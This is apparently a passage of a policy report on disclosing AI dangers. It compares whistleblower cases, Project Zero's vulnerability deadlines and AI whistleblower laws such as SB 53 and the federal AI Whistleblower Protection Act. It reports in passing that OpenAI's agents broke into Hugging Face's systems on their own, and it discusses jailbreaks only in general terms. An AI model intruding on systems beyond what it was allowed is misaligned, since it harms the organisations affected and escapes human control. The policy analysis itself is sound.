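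The engineers charged that the agency used the security label to hide its own slowness. Common Dreams (2012) quoted the complaint that the NRC was withholding information about a serious danger to the public "under the guise of security" while doing little about the danger. It also described an internal communication plan, then four years old, for heading off criticism of how the agency had handled the threat from the dam. The plan is good evidence that officials worried about their reputation, but it does not show that they redacted the report for that reason. The consultation with three other bodies suggests that at least some of the security concern was real.

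Criscione did not deny that terrorists might attack the dam. In December 2012 he and another engineer, Paul Blanch, wrote to the chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, accusing the NRC and Homeland Security of failing to protect the country against terrorist attacks and against accidental failures of dams and gas pipelines (Criscione and Blanch, 2012, *Specific Security Vulnerabilities at the Oconee and Indian Point Nuclear Stations*). Criscione told HuffPost that if the agency believed there was a vulnerability, it should fix it and "not merely withhold it from public discussion".

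He was right that secrecy could have reduced only part of the risk. It might have hindered a saboteur, but it couldn't have stopped the dam from failing in a storm or because of a structural fault. Public attention might have got a higher flood wall built sooner, which would have helped against both sabotage and accidental failure. AI risks divide in a similar way. Keeping a jailbreak secret makes misuse harder, but it doesn't make a model less likely to break into another organisation's systems on its own, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The case for secrecy is weaker when a warning concerns an accident or a loss of control rather than misuse, unless the warning also tells someone how to cause the failure.

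According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Regulatory Crusader*, Criscione asked the inspector general to investigate how the agency handled documents about flood hazards. The inspector general's office instead investigated whether Criscione had improperly released them, and told him that he could resign or it would refer his case to the Justice Department for prosecution. He did not resign, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute. The Union of Concerned Scientists openly takes Criscione's side. But in April 2020 the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints of reprisal against federal employees, announced a settlement between Criscione and the inspector general's office (*OSC Reaches Settlement with Nuclear Regulatory Commission OIG in Whistleblower Retaliation Case*, 2020). The settlement shows that there was a dispute, though it is not a finding that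 the office retaliated.

In April 2016 the Special Counsel also referred Criscione's allegations about the flood risk at Oconee to the NRC's chairman, who had to investigate them and report back. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2016) replied in June. In a letter to the President the following year, the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2017) said that Criscione's disclosure concerned Oconee and 18 other nuclear stations, and that the NRC's internal investigation had found that the agency acted appropriately. The Special Counsel did not seem fully reassured, since the headline on its public notice, *Despite Safety Assurances, Whistleblower Concerns About Flood Risks at Nuclear Power Plants* (2017), went on to say that those concerns "persist".

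None of these inquiries decided whether the redactions had protected the dam or the agency's reputation. The best evidence is what the NRC later chose to release. PEER, a group that supports public employees who raise environmental concerns, obtained the screening report and Criscione's letter through a freedom of information lawsuit. In the report, the agency conceded that someone reading only its licensing documents would probably not have noticed the danger from dam failures, which is awkward for a regulator to admit but of little use to a saboteur.

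In 2014 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014) was still refusing to give Criscione a diagram with design details of the dam, citing an exemption for law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. By March 2017, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2017), the agency had published a separate study of how likely the dam was to fail, withholding only a cross-section of the dam. The later releases suggest that the original secrecy was broader than necessary. They do not prove that every earlier redaction was wrong, because the agency may have released more over time as it came to think the plant was better protected.

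The NRC still makes the security argument. A note on a more recent copy of the report by Perkins and colleagues cites a 2024 agreement with the federal energy regulator on handling information about critical infrastructure.

The dispute also exposes a weakness in any design that sends AI warnings only to a regulator. Perkins and Criscione worked for the regulator and were complaining about its past decisions. An official at an AI regulator who had approved a release, or ignored an earlier report, would have the same motive to call a warning too sensitive to discuss. A second recipient who had no part in the original decision would help. Criscione wrote to Congress, and his letter was in the press about a month later.

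### Peiter Zatko and Twitter's security

In November 2020, Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known security expert who first published under the pseudonym Mudge. Four months earlier, a 17-year-old and his friends had taken over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Elon Musk by phoning employees and asking for their passwords. Twitter dismissed Zatko on 19 January 2022. On 6 July his lawyers, Whistleblower Aid (2022), sent a disclosure to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department.

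Zatko alleged that Twitter had misled its users, regulators and investors about its security, and had been negligent or even complicit when foreign governments tried to infiltrate it. He also accused the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, of telling him to give a board committee documents that both men knew were misleading. In a statement quoted by CNN (2022), Twitter called his account a "false narrative" full of inaccuracies and said its timing seemed designed to harm the company.

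Zatko's own lawyers explained the security reason for secrecy. A researcher who finds a weakness that attackers could exploit usually tells the affected company privately so that it can fix the problem. If the company won't listen, wider disclosure "tips off bad actors", but it also helps users make better decisions and puts pressure on the company. Zatko said he had spent about 14 months pushing for improvements from inside Twitter. According to the disclosure, the company's chief compliance officer also emailed him at least five times in the eight days after his dismissal to ask for his account of the problems. If these accounts are true, Twitter had months to start fixing the problems before the public heard about them.

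Zatko's lawyers prepared more than one version of his disclosure. The copy for Congress is marked "Further Redacted for Congress", which implies that the agencies received a fuller one. On 23 August, 48 days after the filing, the Washington Post and CNN reported on the disclosure. Both had obtained it from a Democratic aide in Congress, according to CNN and the Post's story as republished by the Press Herald. *The Twitter Whistleblower Documents* (Hendrix, 2022) collects what the two outlets published: a cover letter, the 84-page redacted disclosure and two supporting documents.

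Redaction therefore mattered, because the lawyers had already cut the version that reached the press. It is harder to say whether this kept out details that hackers could exploit. The redactions that the lawyers explain at the start cover passages in the exhibits that Twitter might claim as confidential communications with its own lawyers, not security details. The first 23 pages contain no passwords, network addresses or instructions for breaking in, but mostly because they describe Twitter's failings in general terms. One example is that far too many employees had powerful access to the company's systems. Regulators had made the same complaint in 2011, and the 2020 break-in had made the problem obvious.

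A more specific passage describes a tool called ROPO ("Read-Only Phone Only") as probably the company's most effective defence against spam. When a script flagged an account as possibly automated, ROPO stopped it from posting until the owner entered a code that Twitter sent to the associated phone number. According to the disclosure, ROPO blocked more than 10 million such accounts a month, or possibly a week, since Zatko could not remember which. The disclosure also describes most of Twitter's other anti-spam systems as simple, outdated scripts that nobody monitored.

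A spammer could have learned from this, mainly that it was worth acquiring a supply of phone numbers. But anyone whose account ROPO had blocked would already have received the text message and seen how it worked. The new information was that the other defences were weak. Revealing this was a fairly mild attention hazard, and investors and users could hardly have judged Twitter's claims about spam without knowing that.

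The passage was also commercially sensitive. Twitter was then in a dispute with Musk, who had offered to buy the company and now doubted its claim that fewer than 5% of its accounts were spam. Zatko argued in the disclosure that Musk's suspicions were justified, which helped Musk and hurt Twitter. The lawyers said that Zatko had begun preparing the disclosure in early March, before Musk showed any interest in buying. Twitter's point about timing was still fair to raise, because a disclosure can serve someone's business interests whatever its author intended. The disclosure also gives an example of secrecy for its own sake, which may have kept even Twitter from knowing how many of its accounts were spam. Zatko says an inside source told him that senior managers did not want an accurate count because it would damage the company's image and value if it became public.

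For AI companies, the most useful part of the case may be how the lawyers prepared it. They limited the documents to those "reasonably necessary" to prove the alleged violations, citing the *Cafasso* ruling against an employee who had copied too much, and had independent counsel review every exhibit for privileged material. An AI employee could follow the same procedure, but someone with the right technical knowledge would also have to check the files, because a lawyer would not recognise a hazardous laboratory step or a jailbreak hidden in a transcript. The letter from OpenAI's anonymous whistleblowers also leaked after it had gone to the SEC and Congress, so an employee would be wise to write any version for Congress assuming that reporters will read it.

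### Where the comparison breaks down

MacLean, Perkins and Criscione worked for the federal government, under a whistleblower statute that covers dangers as well as violations of law. When Criscione wrote to Congress, he could also rely on a separate 1912 act. Employees of private AI companies have neither protection. Zatko worked for a private company, but he alleged securities fraud and breaches of a 2011 Federal Trade Commission order, so he could report to agencies with the power to act on those violations. None of the three cases tests protection for a private employee who reveals a danger that breaks no law.

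The information was different too. All three disclosures concerned a weak defence that somebody could strengthen: unguarded flights, a low flood wall, lax control over access to a website. Some AI disclosures are similar, but others might reveal a capability, such as a way to get help with a biological weapon, and the people at risk could not protect themselves by repairing anything. The three cases offer little guidance on such disclosures. The aviation and nuclear cases also don't help assess the fear that rivals will profit, because no competitor stood to gain from a flood estimate or a marshal's timetable.

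Three cases are also too few to estimate how often such disclosures cause harm. Suppose none of the three helped an attacker, which nobody has proved. Even if as many as 63% of all such disclosures caused harm, three picked at random would all be harmless about one time in twenty. These cases were not picked at random, either. They are known because they reached the press and left court rulings, released files and published complaints.

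## What does experience with software vulnerabilities show about delaying publication?

Security researchers have reported thousands of software flaws under published rules, and economists have measured how companies and attackers reacted. Their results are better evidence on the effects of publication than three well-known whistleblower cases. A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone misuse a program, for instance to run their own code on another person's computer. Anyone who finds one faces a problem like the tester's, because the details that help the company fix it can also help an attacker.

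The usual solution is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software. The finder publishes only after the vendor has had time to release a patch, a repair that users install. People disagree mostly about how long the finder should wait and who should decide.

### Project Zero's deadlines

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. According to Google Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade, and many repairs took more than six months while some never came. The team now sets the date itself. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days from the private report to release a patch. The team publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch if the vendor meets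 that deadline, and on day 90 if it doesn't.

| What happens | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| The vendor releases a patch on day 47 | Day 77 |
| The vendor releases a patch on day 83 | Day 113 |
| The vendor asks for a 14-day grace period and releases a patch on day 100 | Day 120 |
| The vendor has no patch by day 90 and none is close | Day 90 |
| Attackers are already using the flaw, and the vendor releases a patch on day 5 | Day 35 |
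| Attackers are already using the flaw, and no patch is close by day 7 | Day 7 |

The 30 days give users time to install the patch. In 2020 the team published on day 90 regardless of when the patch came out, so a patch released on day 85 left users five days to install it. Willis (2021) announced the separate installation period.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial that adds an earlier step to its disclosures. Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability privately, it now announces which vendor received the report, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). The announcement resembles the one-sentence claim in the tester's memo, and the full report resembles her method.

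Project Zero lists ten cases in which it extended a deadline. These include Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors, for which it waited 216 days.

### Does publication make vendors act faster?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) uses records from CERT, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and the security website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after publication. Disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, half of its patches would take about 69 days or longer. At 2.5% a day, that figure would fall to about 27 days.

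The Shape of Code blog post *response time* (2016) plotted data that the researchers had shared and suggested that the raw figures contradict the popular belief that public pressure speeds up repairs. But if finders tend to publish flaws that a vendor has already neglected, published flaws will look slow to repair even if publicity speeds up the work. A statistical model can adjust for some of these differences between published and unpublished flaws, but probably not all.

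Vendors have a financial reason to respond. Telang and Wattal found in 2005 that software companies lost market value when someone disclosed a vulnerability in their products.

### Does publication help attackers?

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots, decoy computers on which attacks are easy to recognise because they have no legitimate users. The researchers chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Some of the flaws were still secret in the early periods, so the researchers could compare attacks before and after publication.

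In a simple comparison, flaws published without a patch drew 0.74 more attacks a day than flaws that stayed secret. In a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws, the increase was 0.11 attacks per computer per day, but the researchers gave no margin of error for that figure. Both results suggest that publication helps attackers, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, partly because attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 flaws.

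Keeping a flaw secret did not always prevent attacks either. The researchers recorded 153 instances of a flaw coming under attack during one of the periods, and in 37 of them nobody had yet published the flaw. Attackers also learned from patches. On average, the first attack came 40 days after publication when there was no patch, but 16 days after publication when there was one. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what the vendor changed, then attack users who haven't installed the patch.

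Honeypots record attempted attacks but not damage, and they miss attackers who target a particular victim. A foreign intelligence service that wants one AI company's model weights would not appear in these data.

A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that finders had published in full with flaws disclosed through a limited process. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the target systems. A summary in Temple University's *MIS 9003* course notes adds that the total number of attacks did not change, because attackers were just active earlier. Delaying publication therefore seems to postpone attacks, which is valuable if somebody uses the time to repair the flaw.

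### Why a deadline can work better than secrecy or immediate publication

Publishing a software vulnerability pressures the vendor to fix it but exposes users to attack until a patch arrives. Giving the vendor a deadline before publication lets it avoid the worst publicity by fixing the flaw in time, so users can benefit from the pressure without the exposure. Arora, Telang and Xu reached a similar conclusion in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, which models a public body that chooses how long to protect a vendor from publication. Neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure was the best policy in their model, and the public body could make the vendor work faster by shortening the protected period.

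Project Zero's record fits this reasoning. By July 2025 it had handled 2,131 flaws under the 90-day deadline, and vendors had patched 95.5% of them in time. It published the other 95 without a patch. The team also says that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years. These are Google's own figures and there is no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from vendors taking security more seriously in general. The two Arora studies don't settle whether the deadline helped either, since they measured the effects of publication and not of a threat to publish.

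### Can the same rules cover flaws in AI models?

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) found only two machine learning entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It proposed a parallel process and catalogue for flaws in AI models, including those that are not security holes.

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on others, so reporting it to a single vendor can leave the rest exposed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would label each report and send it to everyone subscribed to that label. Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, for example, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. The paper also calls for a safe harbour to protect testers who follow good-faith rules. Wider sharing has risks, however, and Project Zero usually refuses to show its reports to third parties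 because it has seen such arrangements lead to more leaks and slower patches.

It is also harder to tell when a company has repaired an AI model. *FLARE-AI* (2026) points out that models behave probabilistically and have no clear boundary between an exploited and an unexploited state. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts before a repair and in two of 100 afterwards. Someone has to decide whether two is low enough before anyone can tell whether the company met a deadline.

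The 30 days for installing patches would mostly be unnecessary for a model that runs on the company's own servers, although a finder might still need to wait if other companies' models had the same weakness.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The US government has begun to coordinate vulnerability reports on a larger scale because AI models now find so many flaws. In July 2026 the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for these discoveries. The Treasury leads it, with help from the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Gold Eagle checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Valid reports then go to the platform that CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Experts interviewed by Geller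 thought the government had promised too much, but they also thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

Gold Eagle would not help the tester, because it handles software flaws that AI finds, not a company's decision to release a dangerous model. Participation is voluntary, and the programme coordinates repairs without ordering companies to make them.

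Gold Eagle is still a useful test of whether officials can hold hazardous information safely, because a list of unrepaired flaws in banks and power companies would be very valuable to an attacker. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported at the launch that the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data. The main legal protections for companies that share such information were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

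A provision in the House of Representatives' annual defence bill is closer to the tester's situation. Lau and colleagues describe it as a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, with protections for whistleblowers. It would not cover AI companies in general. The House passed its version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212.

### When the report is about the employer

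Coordinated disclosure works best when the vendor didn't know about the flaw and wants to repair it. In the tester's case, managers already had her results and decided to release the model anyway, so they would learn nothing new from another 90 days of private notice.

The nearest equivalent in software is a flaw that the vendor says it cannot or will not repair. In that case, Project Zero publishes the details with the label "WontFix" and its own assessment of the vendor's response. It reasons that if the vendor doesn't treat the flaw as a security problem, people should be free to discuss it like an ordinary bug. This reasoning only partly fits AI, because a company might refuse to withdraw a model and still be right that a jailbreak is too dangerous to publish. A similar rule for AI could let the tester publish her claim and the record of the company's decision while the jailbreak stays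 restricted.

An employee also takes a greater risk than an outside researcher by telling the company first. Outside researchers sometimes face legal threats, but the vendor doesn't usually pay their salary. The tester's employer could use the waiting period to delete records, search her messages or find another reason to dismiss her. A waiting period is much safer for her if someone outside the company receives the report at the same time and can order the company to preserve the evidence.

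Ninety days may also be too long. If a company plans to publish a model's weights in three weeks, a useful deadline would have to expire before the release, because nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded. Project Zero's seven-day rule for flaws that attackers are already using is a precedent for shortening the wait when harm is close.

Some dangers cannot be patched, such as a dangerous ability in a model that people have already downloaded. In these cases, the passing of a deadline is a good reason to publish a warning but a poor reason to publish the method. Project Zero would publish the details of a software flaw even if it was still unrepaired at the deadline. It argues that this hardly helps attackers, because its reports usually describe only one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another flaw. That argument fails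 for a jailbreak that anybody can paste into a chat window.

Project Zero's other argument for deadlines is that attackers often find the same flaws independently, so a secret flaw becomes more dangerous over time. This is probably true of jailbreaks, since AISI found universal ones in every system it had tested. But an outsider is unlikely to independently discover a decision recorded in a company's internal memo, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The reason to publish such a decision is to hold the company to account.

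A deadline can still help in all these cases, because a recipient who can wait indefinitely has little reason to act. Google's researchers learned this from vendors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's years of delay over the dam above Oconee suggest that it can be true of officials too. The announcement that Project Zero makes in the first week, on a trial basis, could also be adapted into a public notice that names the recipient and the deadline without describing the danger. But naming an AI company would attract more attention than naming an ordinary software vendor, because people expect software to have flaws.

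The deadline also has to be credible. Vendors believe Project Zero will publish because Google can afford lawyers and the team has repeatedly published on schedule. A company has much less reason to believe an employee bound by an NDA, because she could lose her job and be sued if she publishes. Unless the law protects her once the deadline passes, the company can safely ignore the deadline.

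## How do laws that send disclosures to government first work?

A regulator-first law protects disclosures made to government, and often those made inside the company, but not those made to the public. An outsider who finds a software flaw can usually warn only the vendor, but an AI company's employee could also warn an official, who can read her test results without showing them to attackers or competitors. California has enacted a regulator-first law, and a bill for one has been before the U.S. Congress since May 2025.

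LawAI recommends that any federal law set up a hotline or a government office to receive AI warnings, process them and perhaps respond. Employees would know where to report, and their information would reach a body equipped to assess it. If companies worried about their trade secrets, the legislature could protect only reports made to that office. The tester in the bioweapons example could then hand over the jailbreak itself, and a rival would learn about it only if the office leaked it.

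An official recipient is also useful when managers already know about a problem. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the New York Times reported that month that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If that report is accurate, a law that protected only internal complaints would have achieved little there. But if one office is the only protected recipient, the law depends on that office being competent, independent and secure.

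### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk".

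Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

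Some commentary describes an earlier draft, which set the threshold at 100 people and covered contractors and unpaid advisers. The legislature lowered the threshold but narrowed who can use the law.

The tester qualifies if her model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon that could hurt more than 50 people. LawAI criticised the draft for not covering a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. The enacted law still doesn't cover that case, however many people the explosives might kill, because conventional explosives are not on its list.

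SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, so a competitor can't obtain one by filing a records request. The attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but must weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From 2027 the attorney general must also publish an anonymised annual summary, which will give the public some information about how people use the channel without revealing the contents of any report.

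### The federal bill

As introduced in the U.S. Senate, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They may report a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI seriously and specifically endangers national security or the public's health or safety. They may also report a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths and has no list of weapons, so it would cover the explosives example. It could also cover an employee who learns that a chatbot contributes to psychotic episodes in its users.

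Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to delete the phrase about an appropriate response. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that an employer could point to any cosmetic measure as its defence. Suppose the tester's company had added a filter that stopped 60 of 100 known jailbreaks. It could claim that the filter was an appropriate response, a term that no federal case law defines.

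This objection is fair but somewhat overstated. The bill also protects reports of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" to be a violation, so she would have to show good reason to think the filter was inadequate, not prove that it was. She would still be less certain of protection than a federal employee, who needs only a reasonable belief in the danger.

The bill lists many more recipients than LawAI's single office. They include the attorney general, "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", any member or committee of Congress, and people inside the company with authority to act. The text does not require the agency to be American, so read literally, it could cover a foreign regulator. A court might well reject that reading, but Congress could rule it out by adding the word "federal" or a list of agencies. The bill also does not require the worker to use a secure channel or the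 recipient to keep the report secret. Secrecy is a practical concern because Peiter Zatko's disclosure about Twitter reached reporters through a congressional aide.

Researchers at outside evaluation groups are often well placed to see dangerous results, but the bill would not protect them against the AI company whose model they test, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, and evaluators are usually paid by their own organisations. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This should add little security risk, because the group is limited, the company already knows their names, and they have already seen the material.

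Two other federal proposals borrow from the bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in a June 2026 amendment to the annual defence bill. They say the amendment extends protection to contractors, though the original bill already covers independent contractors.

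The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also includes whistleblower terms. Sayidali and colleagues say that all three proposals protect reports made inside and outside the company, base protection on the worker's reasonable belief, and stop companies from enforcing NDAs against whistleblowers, though they rate the draft lower than the other two.

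The draft could also weaken existing protection. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), it would require audits and incident reports from the largest developers and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If courts decided that this included SB 53's employee protections, employees would have to rely on the draft's own terms instead.

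### The EU AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission opened an online reporting tool in November 2025 for people who suspect a breach of the EU's AI Act. Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The tool encrypts reports and lets people stay anonymous while they answer the office's questions and follow its progress. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected workers who report breaches of the AI Act.

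This channel is for breaches of law, which can include failing to manage a danger that no specific rule prohibits. For example, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that released the tester's model in Europe without adequate safeguards might well be breaching that duty. A general legal duty to manage risk makes more dangers unlawful, so an ordinary whistleblower rule covers more of them.

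| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU tool and whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Not enacted | In force |
| Who may report | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | People who learn of a breach through their work |
| What they may report | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Poor response to a substantial and specific danger; breaches of federal law; security lapses | Suspected breaches of the AI Act |
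| Official recipients | State attorney general; federal authorities | Agencies, attorney general, any member or committee of Congress | AI Office; national authorities |
| NDAs | Company may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a protected report | Contract cannot waive the worker's rights | Contract cannot waive the worker's rights |
| Trade secrets | No immunity | No immunity | Immunity if the worker reasonably thought the disclosure necessary to reveal the breach |
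| Secrecy of the report | Exempt from state records requests | No special rule | Encrypted channel; duty to protect the worker's identity |
| Reply to the worker | Monthly updates from large developers on internal reports; no deadline for the state | None required | Worker can follow progress through the tool |

The defence-bill amendment would match the federal bill's column on nearly every point. A worker in San Francisco can't rely on everything in the EU column, though it looks the strongest. The tool may accept her report, but the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, which would probably not help her if an American employer dismissed her in California.

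### Trade secrets, contracts and shares

The federal bill gives job protection but no immunity from trade secret claims. Its clause against waivers prevents an NDA from taking away the tester's right to complain about retaliation. Gitau and colleagues, and Bullock and Arnold, read the clause more broadly, as preventing a company from enforcing the NDA against a protected report. Even on that reading, the company could still sue under trade secret law, because the existing federal immunity requires a suspected violation of law.

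Congress could close this gap with a narrow change that extends the existing immunity to a worker who discloses a secret in confidence to a designated office to report a substantial and specific danger. The worker would remain liable for giving the secret to a competitor or posting it online. The EU's necessity test would be a useful further limit.

NDAs can also silence people who would win in court. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in March 2026 that sweeping NDAs deter reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know that. Sayidali and colleagues cite this finding and want Congress to copy the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule, which penalises a company for imposing such an agreement whether or not the agreement silences anyone. SB 53 already forbids companies from making these contracts. This kind of ban adds almost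 no security risk, because an NDA that exempts protected reports can still forbid every other disclosure.

The risk of losing pay is another deterrent. According to Gitau and colleagues, Anthropic engineers' self-reported median pay is about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in shares or similar awards. The federal bill would provide double back pay, but courts have not settled whether that includes shares an employee hasn't yet earned. Many AI researchers also hold visas that depend on their employer, and the bill doesn't mention immigration status.

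These details matter for security as well as fairness. An employee who expects to lose her savings or her right to stay in the country if she reports officially may say nothing, or may leak anonymously to a reporter. If she leaks, nobody has a chance to remove hazardous information first.

Workers can also struggle to prove why they lost their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company shows otherwise. California already has a similar rule for other workplace complaints.

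### Progress in Congress

The bill has had bipartisan support since Grassley introduced it with three Democrats and two other Republicans. It went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure is quick, but a single senator can stop a bill by objecting, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains. The senator does not have to give a reason. Legal 500 names no objector, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts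 to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, but Grassley's bill may not have been one of them. It is therefore unclear whether anyone in the Senate opposes the bill on security grounds.

The defence bill offered a second route. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 1 December lawmakers were still discussing what to add to the final version, including limits on chip exports. The reporting programme in the House's version covered only the Defense Department, so it would protect far fewer people than the Grassley and Coons amendment.

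A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. If the amendment fails too, someone will have to reintroduce the protections. Democrats will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and the House by at least 259 to 173. Opponents in the Senate could filibuster the bill, in which case Democrats would need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. President Trump could also veto it. He has promised not to hinder the AI industry, though the bill would require little of companies beyond not punishing people who make disclosures.

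The change of control matters even if no bill passes. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will gain subpoena power and that many have promised to investigate technology companies. An employee could then describe a test report to a committee without copying it, and the committee could demand the report from her employer. In most cases she would still lack job protection, because a subpoena to her employer does not prevent her dismissal.

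### Would the office understand the report and act on it?

LawAI wants disclosures to go to an office with experience handling sensitive AI information. It suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, provided the Trump administration kept a Biden-era reporting requirement that the bureau ran. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, now looks better qualified. It tests unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026). CAISI's staff could probably repeat the tester's experiment and tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one.

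But CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. If it used an employee's report against a company, that company might stop submitting models. This gives CAISI a reason to handle complaints gently, even if its staff are honest. A separate office could receive the reports and ask CAISI for technical advice without naming the employee.

A recent case at the Commerce Department shows how a company might influence the department. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, on suspicion of smuggling, and that the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, and officials may refer a case to prosecutors because they take it seriously. But an employee might still hesitate to bring the department a complaint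 about a powerful company.

Officials can also share the industry's outlook. In September 2026 Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", and his administration has relied on voluntary promises by the companies. Officials who answer to the president might feel little pressure to pursue a report that contradicts him. Sending disclosures to state officials reduces this risk, because officials such as California's attorney general do not work for the president. Some states have also been willing to act alone. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

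Events in June 2026 suggest that officials can act on a danger that breaks no law, contrary to another objection. Lau, Frame and Lennett report that the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month, after members of both parties had questioned their legal basis and a legal technology firm had sued. The controls were a blunt and disputed way to stop a release that no safety law forbade. The tester's report might lead to a more careful decision if it gave officials specific evidence, or to an overreaction if they misunderstood it.

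Other agencies can at least demand evidence. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Federal Trade Commission issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October for documents on recent security incidents. The commission enforces consumer protection law, so it is best placed to act if a company has misled its customers about a danger.

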